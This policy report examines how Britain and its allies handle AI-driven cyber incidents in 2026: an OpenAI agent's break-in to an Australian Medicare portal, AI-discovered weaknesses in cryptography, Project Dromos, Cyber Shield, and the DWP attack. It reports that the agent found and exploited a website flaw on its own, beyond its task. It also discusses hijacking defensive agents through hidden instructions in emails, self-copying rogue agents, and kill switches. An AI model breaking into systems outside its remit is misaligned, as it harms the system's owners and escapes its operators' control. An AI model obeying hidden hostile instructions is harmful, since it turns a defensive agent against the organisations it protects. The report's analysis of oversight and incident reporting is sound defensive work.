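Albanese made the incident public in late September, while at the United Nations in New York. He told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had taken far too long and that the way it had notified the government was unacceptable. In October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee and described new internal controls, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

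The government began with its own computers, ordering departments to urgently review the security of outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). It also commissioned a rapid review, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) ran with ASD, the AI Safety Institute, Services Australia and others. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but withheld the findings behind them.

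PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that OpenAI had disclosed the incident too late and in the wrong way. It also found that Australia's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise something this new. Because officials were unsure whether the incident was unusual, they did not consider its wider implications early on. A technician at Services Australia correctly understood the email as describing a flaw in a website. The far more important fact was that an AI system had found and used the flaw on its own, but dealing with that was not the technician's job.

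The headline of Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) overstates one of the reviewers' recommendations. They asked the government to "consider" compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, so in accepting the recommendation, ministers committed only to considering this. Ministers may go further in the AI safety law they plan to introduce in 2027.

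A reporting deadline that started when a company discovered an incident could have removed most of the 29 days that OpenAI waited, but not the 54 days before it discovered the incident. To discover incidents sooner, a company has to monitor its agents while they work, or at least check the records within days. A strict deadline might discourage a company from looking hard for old incidents, unless the law also requires it to monitor its agents.

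Ministers will also look at options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Computer crime laws usually depend on intent, which makes them hard to apply when an agent breaks into a system and nobody at the company meant it to. The new offence would depend on whether the company had taken reasonable steps to stop the agent. Australia would still have to enforce the law against a company across the Pacific. The reviewers seem to have had this in mind when they advised the government to encourage AI companies to set up research and safety work in Australia, where it would have more influence over them.

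### How the allies divide the work

The Australian case also shows which agencies handle a rogue agent in practice. ASD and the AI Safety Institute took part in the review. Bot Mutiny does not list the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic security service, among the participants. ASIO has mainly been concerned about AI as a tool for extremists. Its director-general, Mike Burgess, said in an April 2024 speech that AI was likely to make radicalisation easier and faster.

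ASIO's legal duties may be part of the reason. The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Act 1979 defines security by a closed list of threats, including espionage, sabotage, politically motivated violence and foreign interference. Canada's law on the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) has a similar list, whereas the British law on MI5 is open-ended. An AI agent that breaks into a website while looking for statistics fits neither list well. If a foreign state had sent the agent, both services would have a clear role.

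| Country | Signals or cyber agency | Domestic security service | AI testing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | ASD | ASIO | Australian AI Safety Institute |
| Canada | CSE | CSIS | Canadian AI Safety Institute |
| New Zealand | GCSB | New Zealand Security Intelligence Service | None in the international network at its launch |
| France | ANSSI | DGSI | INESIA |

Australia's government planned for its young institute to monitor and test AI systems and to advise ministers and existing regulators, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* reports that the institute has begun testing frontier systems. Its first publication, in August 2026, was a Gradient Institute study of what can go wrong when different organisations' AI agents interact (GovTech Review, *Government report explores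 risks and controls for AI agents*, 2026). The subject was well chosen, but a body meant to monitor AI risks should not have to wait nine days to learn that an AI agent has broken into a government website.

Canada founded its AI Safety Institute (CAISI, the same abbreviation as the American testing body) in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute funds university research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and runs projects on government priorities through the National Research Council. It is more of a research programme than AISI, whose own staff test unreleased models. CSE's Canadian Centre for Cyber Security is responsible for threat assessment, and its *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025-2026* lists AI's amplification of cyber threats as one of the main trends. CSIS deals with spies and extremists who use AI.

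New Zealand relies mostly on its NCSC, the cyber centre inside GCSB. The centre's *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI* turns the Five Eyes advice into steps that a small technical team can follow, such as installing updates automatically where an interruption would do little harm and isolating old systems that cannot be replaced. This is a sensible use of a small country's resources, since its agencies would struggle to test frontier models as thoroughly as AISI and would learn little that their allies did not already know. But it leaves New Zealand dependent on what those allies choose to share.

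Australia's Home Affairs department similarly told agencies that they did not need the most advanced AI models to stay protected and should first fix long-neglected security basics, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The Medicare incident supports this advice, because the agent got in through a flaw in an ordinary public website.

France, which is not in the Five Eyes, has put its AI testing closest to its national security bodies. In January 2025 it created INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister, steers INESIA together with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. INESIA is a partnership rather than a new agency. Its members are the national cyber agency ANSSI, the computer science institute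 Inria, the measurement laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that studies digital platforms.

ANSSI belongs to the SGDSN, so a French official who learns of a dangerous model ability can report it to the people who plan for national emergencies without crossing many departmental boundaries. The other partner, the economy ministry, also wants French AI companies such as Mistral to succeed, which creates the same tension as in Britain. Because INESIA borrows its experts from four organisations with other work to do, it may struggle to respond quickly when a developer offers a new model for a few days.

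### What the international network shares

AISI, its American counterpart and the institutes of Australia, Canada and France belong to a network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The other founding members were Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Commission. The members originally called it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. GovTech Review's report on Australia's priorities gives its current name as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

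The members mostly share methods. Two institutes can get different results from the same model because one worded the questions differently or gave the model more attempts, and common methods make such differences easier to trace. Common software also helps. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use Inspect, AISI's testing tool.

By mid-2025 members had run three joint testing exercises. In a 2024 pilot they tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, several languages and its tendency to make things up, and found that small differences in method could change the results. They then tested two open models in ten languages and found safeguards somewhat weaker outside English. This matters for Kenya or Singapore because a developer may have checked a model's refusals mainly in English. In the third they examined AI agents, looking at leaks of sensitive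 information, fraud and cyber security.

These exercises focused on testing methods and used models that were already available. They did not give every member early access to the most dangerous unreleased systems. Each government depends on its own relations with developers, or on a close ally, for that access. In July 2026, for example, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 together without the rest of the network.

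The Five Eyes have exchanged secrets under agreements that go back to the 1940s, and the country that supplies intelligence normally controls who else may see it. Intelligence loses much of its value if the other side learns that anyone has it. A testing method, by contrast, becomes more valuable as more people use it and find its mistakes, so the network can publish most of its work and include countries that would never see Five Eyes secrets.

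Some findings don't fully fit either system. If testers discover a phrase that gets a popular model to explain how to culture a pathogen, every country where people use the model would benefit from knowing how serious the problem is. But each additional government that has the phrase makes a leak more likely. Testers can share the severity of the problem widely and give the details only to the developer and a few trusted agencies. A country outside that group, such as Kenya, would then have to trust the testers' assessment without seeing the evidence, as the public does with a classified threat assessment.

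Even the closest allies do not share everything about AI. In their June statement, the six agencies described their partnership as "deep and transparent" and promised to share information about threats. Three months later the White House delayed AISI's access to new models. There is no sign that the Americans stopped sharing information about threats, but an ally that is warned about a model and cannot test it has to rely on someone else's judgement of how far the warning applies to its own hospitals and power stations.

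In the Medicare case, neither system is publicly known to have warned Australia. OpenAI had the records of what its agent did, and Australia found out through an email from OpenAI.

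## The December 2026 disclosure of weaknesses in cryptography

In December 2026 the US government warned the NCSC through classified channels about mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and reported them to the US government. The public learned of them after both governments and still does not know which algorithms are weak.

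### What the cryptography protects

Cryptography keeps bank logins, calls and chats private, and helps keep hackers out of cars and electrical grids (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Public-key cryptography lets two computers with no earlier contact agree on a secret while others listen. It also lets a phone check that a software update came from the manufacturer. Each user has a public key that anyone may see and a private key that nobody else should be able to work out. In RSA, one of the two main systems, working out the private key means finding two enormous prime numbers from their product. The other, elliptic-curve cryptography, relies on a different hard problem and needs much shorter keys.

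A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, but nobody has built one. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) describes the replacements as algorithms designed to be secure against such a machine. They run on ordinary computers, so organisations can switch now. The American standards body NIST has published a set that most of the world is adopting.

### How the news travelled

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that the models had found the weaknesses "in recent months" and that the companies had "promptly" told the US government. The companies are keeping the exact dates secret, so outsiders cannot check how prompt they were.

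A Reuters report of 6 December, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two unnamed sources who said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic paused in October. If that is right, the NSA was probably worried about two months before it warned the public.

British financial regulators were also worried before the American announcement. On 30 November, Clancy (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security* that the Bank had stressed the need to act quickly at an industry roundtable. The next day Katharine Braddick, head of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, told MPs she was concerned. She urged firms to make contingency plans for weaknesses in their cryptography,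 according to Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026).

Quantum computers alone would be reason enough for the roundtable, though the regulators may have had a private warning. Anthropic had also published different research the day before Braddick spoke, describing a theoretical quantum attack on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. Anthropic had first shown the work to outside cryptographers and the US government. The NCSC judged that it did not threaten post-quantum cryptography (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

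On 2 December the NSA, the cyber security agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director revealed the secret finding in a joint statement. They wrote that AI companies had reported discoveries that weakened some cryptography now in use, but that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

The NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum algorithms. In technical guidance, it told them to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that are common in websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Where operators could not yet upgrade a system, a larger version of an older algorithm, such as 3,072-bit RSA, might serve as a stopgap. The NSA did not write that any of the unapproved methods had been broken.

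Two findings emerged within three days, and many people confused them. NCSC chief executive Richard Horne responded to the American advisory on the day it came out, and the agency's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, distinguished between the two findings on 3 December. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), he told journalists that the secret finding concerned algorithms in use today and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's published research. Whitehouse called the secret finding "new" and "valid", but he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and said people generally should not worry about their bank accounts.

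Two days later the companies confirmed that their models had made the discoveries behind the American announcement.

### What the public still does not know

| Question | Public answer by 6 December |
|---|---|
| Is there a danger now? | No immediate threat to the public, according to the companies and the NCSC |
| Are NIST's post-quantum standards affected? | No |
| Which algorithms are weak? | Withheld, except that some are in current use |
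| How weak are they? | Withheld |
| Would an attack need a quantum computer? | The NCSC declined to say |
| How did the models find the weaknesses? | Withheld |
| How soon will the two companies switch their own systems? | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |

The companies have also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. They are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

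*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects experts' guesses about the missing details. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA had flagged that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, said a reliable source had told him that one such curve, P-256, was broken. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing, and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

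According to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the research had not broken RSA-2048, a version of RSA used in online finance. This is consistent with both Valsorda's guess and Prince's advice, since Prince was recommending a cautious assumption and an algorithm can be weaker than people thought without being broken.

Cryptographers call an algorithm "broken" when any attack on it takes clearly less work than it is supposed to require, even if the attack is still impractical. The best published attack on P-256 with an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If a model found one that took 2¹⁰⁰, it would be 268 million times faster, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. An attack that took 2⁸⁰ steps would take the same machine two weeks. Cryptographers could call P-256 broken in both cases, but only the second would be an emergency.

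The official assurances suggest that the situation is closer to the first case. Geller (2026) likewise reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But attacks usually improve once somebody has found the first one, so even a weakness that is harmless today is a good reason to start replacing the algorithm.

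### Time to repair against knowing what to repair

Companies that find an ordinary software flaw usually tell the software's maker privately, wait for a fix and then publish the details. The flaw stays secret for weeks or months, and most users can install the fix in minutes. Cryptography takes far longer to replace because it is built into payment terminals, factory machines and satellites, some of which need new hardware. The NCSC allows organisations until the end of 2030 to move their highest-priority systems to new cryptography.

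Nobody can count on keeping the weaknesses secret for that long. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so a third with an equally strong model might well do the same. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Even if the gap is a year, the weaknesses will stop being secret long before most organisations have finished the switch.

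Keeping the weakness secret for a few months may still be worthwhile, because it gives the most attractive targets time to replace the affected algorithm first. Publishing a working attack while banks still depend on the algorithm would be reckless. Naming the algorithm is less dangerous, but a hostile government would then know where to direct its own models, and much of the difficulty in research lies in knowing which problems can be solved.

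Anthropic could disclose more in July, when nothing in use was at risk. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a new signature scheme, and another on a cut-down version of the common cipher AES. Outsiders could check that work. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone could confirm the attack on a weaker version of HAWK by running the code for a few hours. A theoretical speed-up, like the one against AES, is harder to check, even with a computer-verified proof, because an expert has to confirm that it proves the right statement. Outsiders have neither code nor a proof for the December finding.

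Because of the secrecy, the public can't judge its own exposure. A company that uses RSA in some products and elliptic curves in others doesn't know which to replace first. Soghoian fears that organisations will rush through upgrades like those made before the year 2000, without the years of planning and testing those had, and take important systems offline. Bitcoin depends on elliptic curves, and its price fell sharply as investors reacted without knowing what was wrong.

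The delay does more harm to encrypted messages than to digital signatures. A bank that replaces a weak signature algorithm before anyone can forge a signature loses nothing. But the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and no upgrade can protect messages they have already copied. A diplomat or a journalist's source might have communicated differently in October if they had known what the NSA knew.

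Officials can reply that the advice would be nearly the same whatever the algorithm was, since the post-quantum standards replace both RSA and elliptic curves. This is their best argument, and probably enough for most organisations. A small business mainly needs its suppliers to send updates. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum encryption, and that people with reputable services and automatic updates will get the rest of the improvement without doing anything. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) also advises organisations to make their cryptography easy to change, which would help against later discoveries.

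The argument is weaker for organisations that cannot switch soon. A hospital with old equipment needs to know whether it has one year or ten, and "no immediate threat" could mean either. The agencies could give a rough idea of how much work an attack would take without explaining how to carry it out. This might give attackers a hint, but skilled readers like Valsorda are already finding hints in the NSA's guidance that the hospital's IT manager probably misses.

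Letting the NSA decide alone is also risky because it breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it can benefit from a weakness that stays secret. Soghoian asks whether it already knew about these weaknesses. Whitehouse's word "new" suggests it did not, though he may only have meant that nobody had published the discovery. The NSA did tell people to stop using the older algorithms, which it probably would not have done if it mainly wanted to keep exploiting them.

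### Why Britain heard second

The statement from Anthropic and OpenAI, both American companies, mentions telling only the US government. No public evidence shows that they told the NCSC or AISI directly. AISI's agreements with both companies may not have helped it learn of the weaknesses, because the companies' own researchers made the discoveries and AISI's published cyber tests measure whether models can break into computers, not whether they can discover new mathematics.

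The NCSC responded to the American advisory within hours and vouched for the finding a day later, which suggests that the Americans had shared it in advance. Its parent organisation, GCHQ, employs cryptographers who could check such a result, but it is not public whether they did so or accepted the NSA's judgement. Most other governments had to rely on the few paragraphs that were made public.

But Britain received the information on American terms. When journalists asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, Whitehouse said those questions were "for NSA". Under the usual rules for shared intelligence, the NCSC could know exactly which British systems were weak but be unable to tell their owners. The Prime Minister's office said that it agreed with the NSA's assessment and that the danger was neither imminent nor pervasive, according to The News International's *Britain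 says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

British organisations have conflicting signals about how quickly to switch to post-quantum cryptography. The Bank of England told lenders on 2 December to switch as soon as possible, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026). The NCSC has kept its deadline of the end of 2030, though Whitehouse stressed that it was not optional. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, intend to finish about three and a half years earlier. They may be able to move faster because they are richer and have newer systems than a British hospital or water company, but outsiders cannot rule out that they are hurrying because of something they know. NIST has promised a faster American timetable, which would put pressure on the NCSC to shorten its own.

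Britain's position could get worse under rules that, according to Reuters' sources, the NSA was considering. The rules would give the NSA a "first look" at significant AI code-breaking results and require US security clearances for sensitive work. Some cryptographers from other countries might then lose access to their own research. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, and the NSA did not respond to its questions. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". In their joint statement, the companies were less willing to accept limits on research and pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs".

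The chair of the Commons technology committee called for urgent regulation (Politics Home, *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair*, 2026). Parliament could require companies that sell AI in Britain to tell the NCSC about such findings as soon as they tell the US government. The news would then reach the NCSC in one fewer step than it did in 2026, unless the US government had already classified the finding and forbidden the company to share it.

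## What the UK government is doing to prepare and defend

On 26 November 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) took down its online benefit and pension services after a cyber attack. Officials believe the attackers used AI tools. The government was already preparing several defences against such attacks. It had tried one, an AI search for flaws in its own software, in 18 departments. Most of the others had a budget or a minister's promise but were not yet running.

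| Measure | What it is for | New money | Stage on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability-monitoring service | Speeding up repairs to government systems | None announced | Running |
| Project Dromos | Searching government code for flaws with AI | £24 million | Piloted, now expanding |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | Finding flaws in critical infrastructure and the wider economy | £70 million | Funded |
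| Cyber Shield | Detecting and blocking attacks with AI agents | £60 million | First phase funded |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Security and reporting duties for essential services | Not applicable | Not yet law |
| Rules on AI incidents and near misses | Learning from AI systems that go wrong | Not applicable | Proposed |
| Response to AI agent incidents | Containing agents that act outside their instructions | None announced | Planning under way |

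### Finding flaws before attackers do

In 2026 the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT, held weekly hackathons for staff from nine government organisations. The centre gave the teams access to frontier models and let each build its own tools for finding flaws in government software. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the centre's account of the hackathons, describes three of the teams' methods.

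One team passed each piece of code through a chain of six AI agents, each checking and challenging the previous agent's work. In one case, an agent downgraded a flaw after finding that a backup mechanism was in place. A member of the team then checked everything by hand. Another team ran ordinary scanning programs first, then had a model follow up the results and work out whether an attacker could combine several flaws. A third department turned its audit of hundreds of services into reusable instructions for a model, so that other staff could repeat the audit the same way.

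The teams reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, about £32 per finding, not counting staff time. One of the critical flaws was in the automated system that handles new code for an important government service. The system had safeguards against code changes proposed by strangers but not against comments on proposed changes, so a stranger could put a command in a comment and the system would run it. An attacker might have used this to steal the system's access tokens and then tamper with the service's code.

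Project Dromos appears to have begun that month. The government planned it as a four-week pilot and then extended it to live government systems, Martin reported. By December, two pilots had covered 548 code repositories in 18 departments and produced 1,352 findings, according to *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026). Officials said they had no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the findings, and that departments had repaired all the critical weaknesses.

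The total of 1,352 is a poor guide to how much danger the government was in. The government has not published how many of the flaws were critical or which departments had them. In the first month, staff already understood some of the findings and had put other protections in place. It is also unclear how many of the less serious flaws remain, which matters because attackers can chain minor flaws together, as the Australian cyber agency has warned. In October the Cabinet Office credited the pilots with helping to fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities, but in December the government said only that the critical ones had been fixed.

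The first pilot used code that the government publishes openly. Staff could send it to an outside AI company with few extra checks, but attackers can read it too, and many criminal gangs could afford to spend £13,000. The next phase extends to private code, which may contain more flaws because fewer people have looked at it. Departments will have to decide how much of that code to show to a model developer that is probably American.

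Repairing flaws takes longer than finding them. The agents produced possible flaws far faster than people could check them, and a badly planned search gave overstretched security teams more to read. The centre concluded that "finding isn't the same as fixing". However, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that the central monitoring service had helped cut the time taken to repair weaknesses from 50 days to eight (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The NCSC now wants organisations to install security updates within hours.

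The National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre (NERV) is meant to look for weaknesses in the rest of the country. The Chancellor, John Healey, gave it £70 million in the October Budget, days after flaws in PHP had forced government websites across Europe offline, according to *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026). NERV will build on existing NCSC projects.

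NERV has a harder job than Dromos because a government department can hand over its code and repair it, while NERV will often have to examine a private company's systems from outside and then persuade the company to act. NERV will also hold a list of unrepaired weaknesses in Britain's infrastructure, which a hostile intelligence service would want to steal.

### AI agents that defend networks

Departments and companies will never repair every flaw in time, so the government also wants AI agents that can react during an attack. The NCSC announced Cyber Shield in May 2026 and explained its plans in July. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the NCSC argued that attackers can already use AI to scout targets and search for flaws in minutes, work that used to take weeks. Human defenders may then have too little time to notice the attackers.

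Under the plan, the NCSC will supply a platform and threat intelligence, while security companies and open-source developers build the agents. Each agent will work inside an organisation, under its authority, but can communicate with agents elsewhere. For example, if an agent at one hospital detected traffic to a server that criminals control, agents at other hospitals could block that server within seconds. Computer Weekly reported that Peter Haigh of the NCSC has also described "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend against them, without necessarily needing a person to step in.

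The first phase will concentrate on detecting and blocking attacks. It has £60 million, including a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cyber security companies. Later, the NCSC wants agents to contain breaches and repair systems automatically. The Treasury has not announced when the agents will start work or how much they may do without human approval. The government is looking into a "regulatory sandbox", where companies could test such agents under supervision.

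Even a very accurate agent can do damage if it has the authority to act. At a busy organisation, it might check a million connections a day. If it wrongly blocked one harmless connection in 100,000, it would interrupt about ten a day, and one of those might link a hospital to its blood laboratory. Staff can undo a block quickly, so blocking is a sensible first power to give an agent. Staff would have much more trouble recovering if the agent rewrote a working program or shut down the wrong server.

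Attackers could also hijack the agents by hiding instructions in the suspicious emails and files that the agents have to read. If agents act on one another's reports, a single hijacked agent could cause hundreds of organisations to block a harmless service. The NCSC wants agents to be able to identify and trust each other, according to IT Pro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*. That would keep out impostors, but not genuine agents that attackers had hijacked.

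The NCSC gives other organisations more cautious advice. In guidance written with foreign partners, it tells them to start small and use agents only for low-risk tasks, according to an NCSC blog post reprinted by New Business. Defending a power station is not low-risk, so the NCSC could follow its own advice by letting Cyber Shield's agents only raise alarms and block known malicious addresses until they have a good record. This would slow the defence in the meantime, while attackers would face no such restriction.

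People in the security industry have mostly welcomed Cyber Shield but doubt whether the government can deliver it. Pete Luban of AttackIQ told IT Pro that the biggest challenge would be getting government, infrastructure operators and private companies to share intelligence that others could trust and act on. A company that has just been breached may not want its competitors to know. Kevin Marriott of Immersive thought Cyber Shield could be a significant step forward as part of a well-considered strategy, but not if it became "ungoverned AI" without clear oversight.

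Another worry is dependence on foreign suppliers. According to a commentary published by RUSI, the long-term question for government and critical infrastructure is how to use the best tools without depending on the firms that make them. Britain had some experience of this problem in June, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's strongest models. A national defence system built on one of those models might have stopped working that day.

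The challenge fund is a partial answer. In the hackathons, many models at or near the frontier scanned code about equally well when people used them carefully, so Britain could probably fall back on a weaker model for that job. But nobody has yet shown that a weaker model could stop a fast-moving intruder.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government's main legal measure is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament has not yet passed. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the Bill would tighten the security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and the IT providers that manage other organisations' systems. All would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would face tougher fines for breaking the rules.

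Fast reporting is particularly useful against AI agents, because an attacker can try the same weakness on hundreds of organisations in one night. A report from one hospital could protect the next. But 24 hours may be too long, because GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to take over a hardened network in AISI's November test.

On 12 October ministers proposed using the Bill, or the wider rules around it, to deal with failures of AI itself. They wanted to protect essential services from loss of control and to find ways of identifying and reporting serious AI incidents, as well as near misses, in which an AI system goes wrong but does little or no harm. Muncaster described these proposals as coming amendments to the Bill, but the Cabinet Office promised only to "explore" changes and to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to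 carry them out.

Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, an American security company, told Muncaster that the success of a reporting duty would depend on which organisations it covered, what counted as "frontier" and how officials defined an incident. If the Australian Medicare case happened in Britain under the Bill as it stands, for example, quite possibly nobody would have to report it. OpenAI knew what its agent had done, but it does not run a hospital or a power station. The agency with the faulty website was part of the government, and the Bill does not yet cover government services.

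Near misses are harder to define. An agent that tries to reach the internet and is blocked by a firewall has done no damage, but the attempt may be the best warning of what a less restricted agent will do. OpenAI had to search billions of runs to find its Australian incident. A regulator could not read reports of every blocked attempt, but if developers had to report only the worrying ones, each company would decide for itself which those were. Ministers could reduce this problem by publishing examples and by promising not to punish companies for near misses they report promptly.

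A reporting duty does not help with incidents a company has not noticed, as the Medicare case showed, so Baker also wanted the government to require proper oversight of agents while they run. Her employer sells security products and would gain from such a rule, but her argument is still a good one.

Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells software for controlling logins, wanted ministers to consider kill switches as part of the Bill. "Everyone wants a 'big red button' to turn off rogue AI agents," he said. A company could quite easily build one that cancels its own agents' logins and stops the computers they run on. It would be much less useful against an agent that had copied itself to someone else's computers or that nobody had noticed.

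### Planning for an incident with AI agents

The NCSC, AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) are also working out how the country should respond to a serious incident involving AI agents. The cyber minister, Liz Lloyd, is now a DCMS minister. The Cabinet Office thinks such an incident could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments normally prepare for, and that Britain will need new expertise to deal with it. Ministers have announced the work but not published a plan.

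In most emergencies, officials have time to collect reports, find out what is going on, brief ministers and call a meeting. When OpenAI emailed Australia about the Medicare incident, the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. The delay did little harm because the agent had finished months earlier. If it had still been running, it could have broken into many other systems while officials were confirming the first report.

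Thousands of organisations may use the same AI model, so a fault in it could appear in hospitals, banks and councils at the same time, whereas a flood or a factory explosion happens in one place. Each organisation would at first see only its own problem. Some of the people trying to help might be relying on the same model.

Officials would also need to know who could stop the agents. The developer may be in California, the computers in Ireland and the victims in Leeds. The developer could switch off the model for everyone, but that might also disable tools that a hospital depends on. A useful plan would therefore name the person who makes that decision and list contacts at each developer and cloud company. Officials would also need to rehearse it. They can do this without a new law, but a company could refuse a request to shut down a popular product, and Britain has no specific power to force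 it.

Planning is cheap compared with Cyber Shield or NERV, and much of the same plan would help against a human attacker who had set hundreds of agents loose. It could still sound excessive, because people have so far been able to stop every known rogue agent and the incidents of 2026 were mostly small. A planner with limited money might prefer to spend it on old servers.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

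The DWP, which pays the state pension and most benefits for people of working age, spends more than any other British government department. By Friday 27 November, the day after the attack, it was working with the NCSC, according to Kelly's *DWP cyber attack* (2026). ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026) reported that the department confirmed on Saturday that the attack had been deliberate.

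Payments continued throughout, and people could still use phone lines and Jobcentres. The online platform for Universal Credit, a benefit which millions of people receive, was working again by 2 December, six days after the attack. Online services for pensions and for personal independence payments, which help people with disabilities, were still down, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026).

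On 30 November Andy Burnham told MPs that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. Later in the same answer he went further, saying "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reported that his office said only that the evidence "suggested" AI. Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, said his department believed the attack was malicious and enabled by AI tools.

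Speed alone is weak evidence of AI, because ordinary hacking programs can try thousands of passwords or addresses a minute. Investigators would learn more from how the attacker reacted to surprises. If an intruder responded to unusual errors with suitable new commands a second later, hour after hour, it probably wouldn't be a person typing. The government may have meant something like this by "nature", but it has not explained the term. The NCSC had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks two days before, which makes the official view more plausible, but the report could also have made investigators quicker to see AI in ambiguous evidence.

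The public does not know how the attackers got in, whether AI carried out most of the attack or helped human hackers, or who was responsible. The government has not said which agency judged that AI was involved. Some of the affected systems held personal data. The DWP found "no evidence of customer data loss", and Burnham told MPs that there was no evidence "at this point" that anyone had taken personal data. It can take investigators weeks to establish what an intruder copied.

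How much the government's new measures would have helped depends mostly on how the attackers got in. If they exploited a flaw in the DWP's own code, Dromos might have found it had the programme started earlier and covered more. If they used a stolen password, searching the code would have made no difference. It is not public whether the DWP was one of the 18 departments.

Cyber Shield seems the best match on paper. The DWP protected itself by taking whole services offline, which is effective but crude. An agent that noticed the intrusion early might have isolated a few machines and kept the department's other services running. It might also have made the same decision as the staff, or a worse one. This is speculation, because Cyber Shield had only been budgeted for when the attack happened.

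The reporting duty would probably have achieved very little, because the DWP involved the NCSC within about a day. The Bill also does not cover government services. Ministers responded to the attack by promising an amendment, but it commits them only to review whether the Bill's new rules should cover those services. It is awkward to require a water company to meet standards that the department paying state pensions does not have to meet. Ministers can reply that they can give departments orders without a law and that fining a department only moves public money around. However, they have been able to give such orders for years, and when they published a Government Cyber Action Plan in January 2026, they admitted that their approach had failed and that they could not meet their target of securing all government organisations against known vulnerabilities by 2030.

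Louis Mosley of Palantir called the attack a wake-up call and said that AI finds vulnerabilities faster than defenders can catch them. AIAIAI.FYI noted that Palantir has contracts worth more than £600 million with the NHS, the Ministry of Defence and the police, so the company may profit if the government acts on his warning. His description of the problem is still close to the NCSC's.

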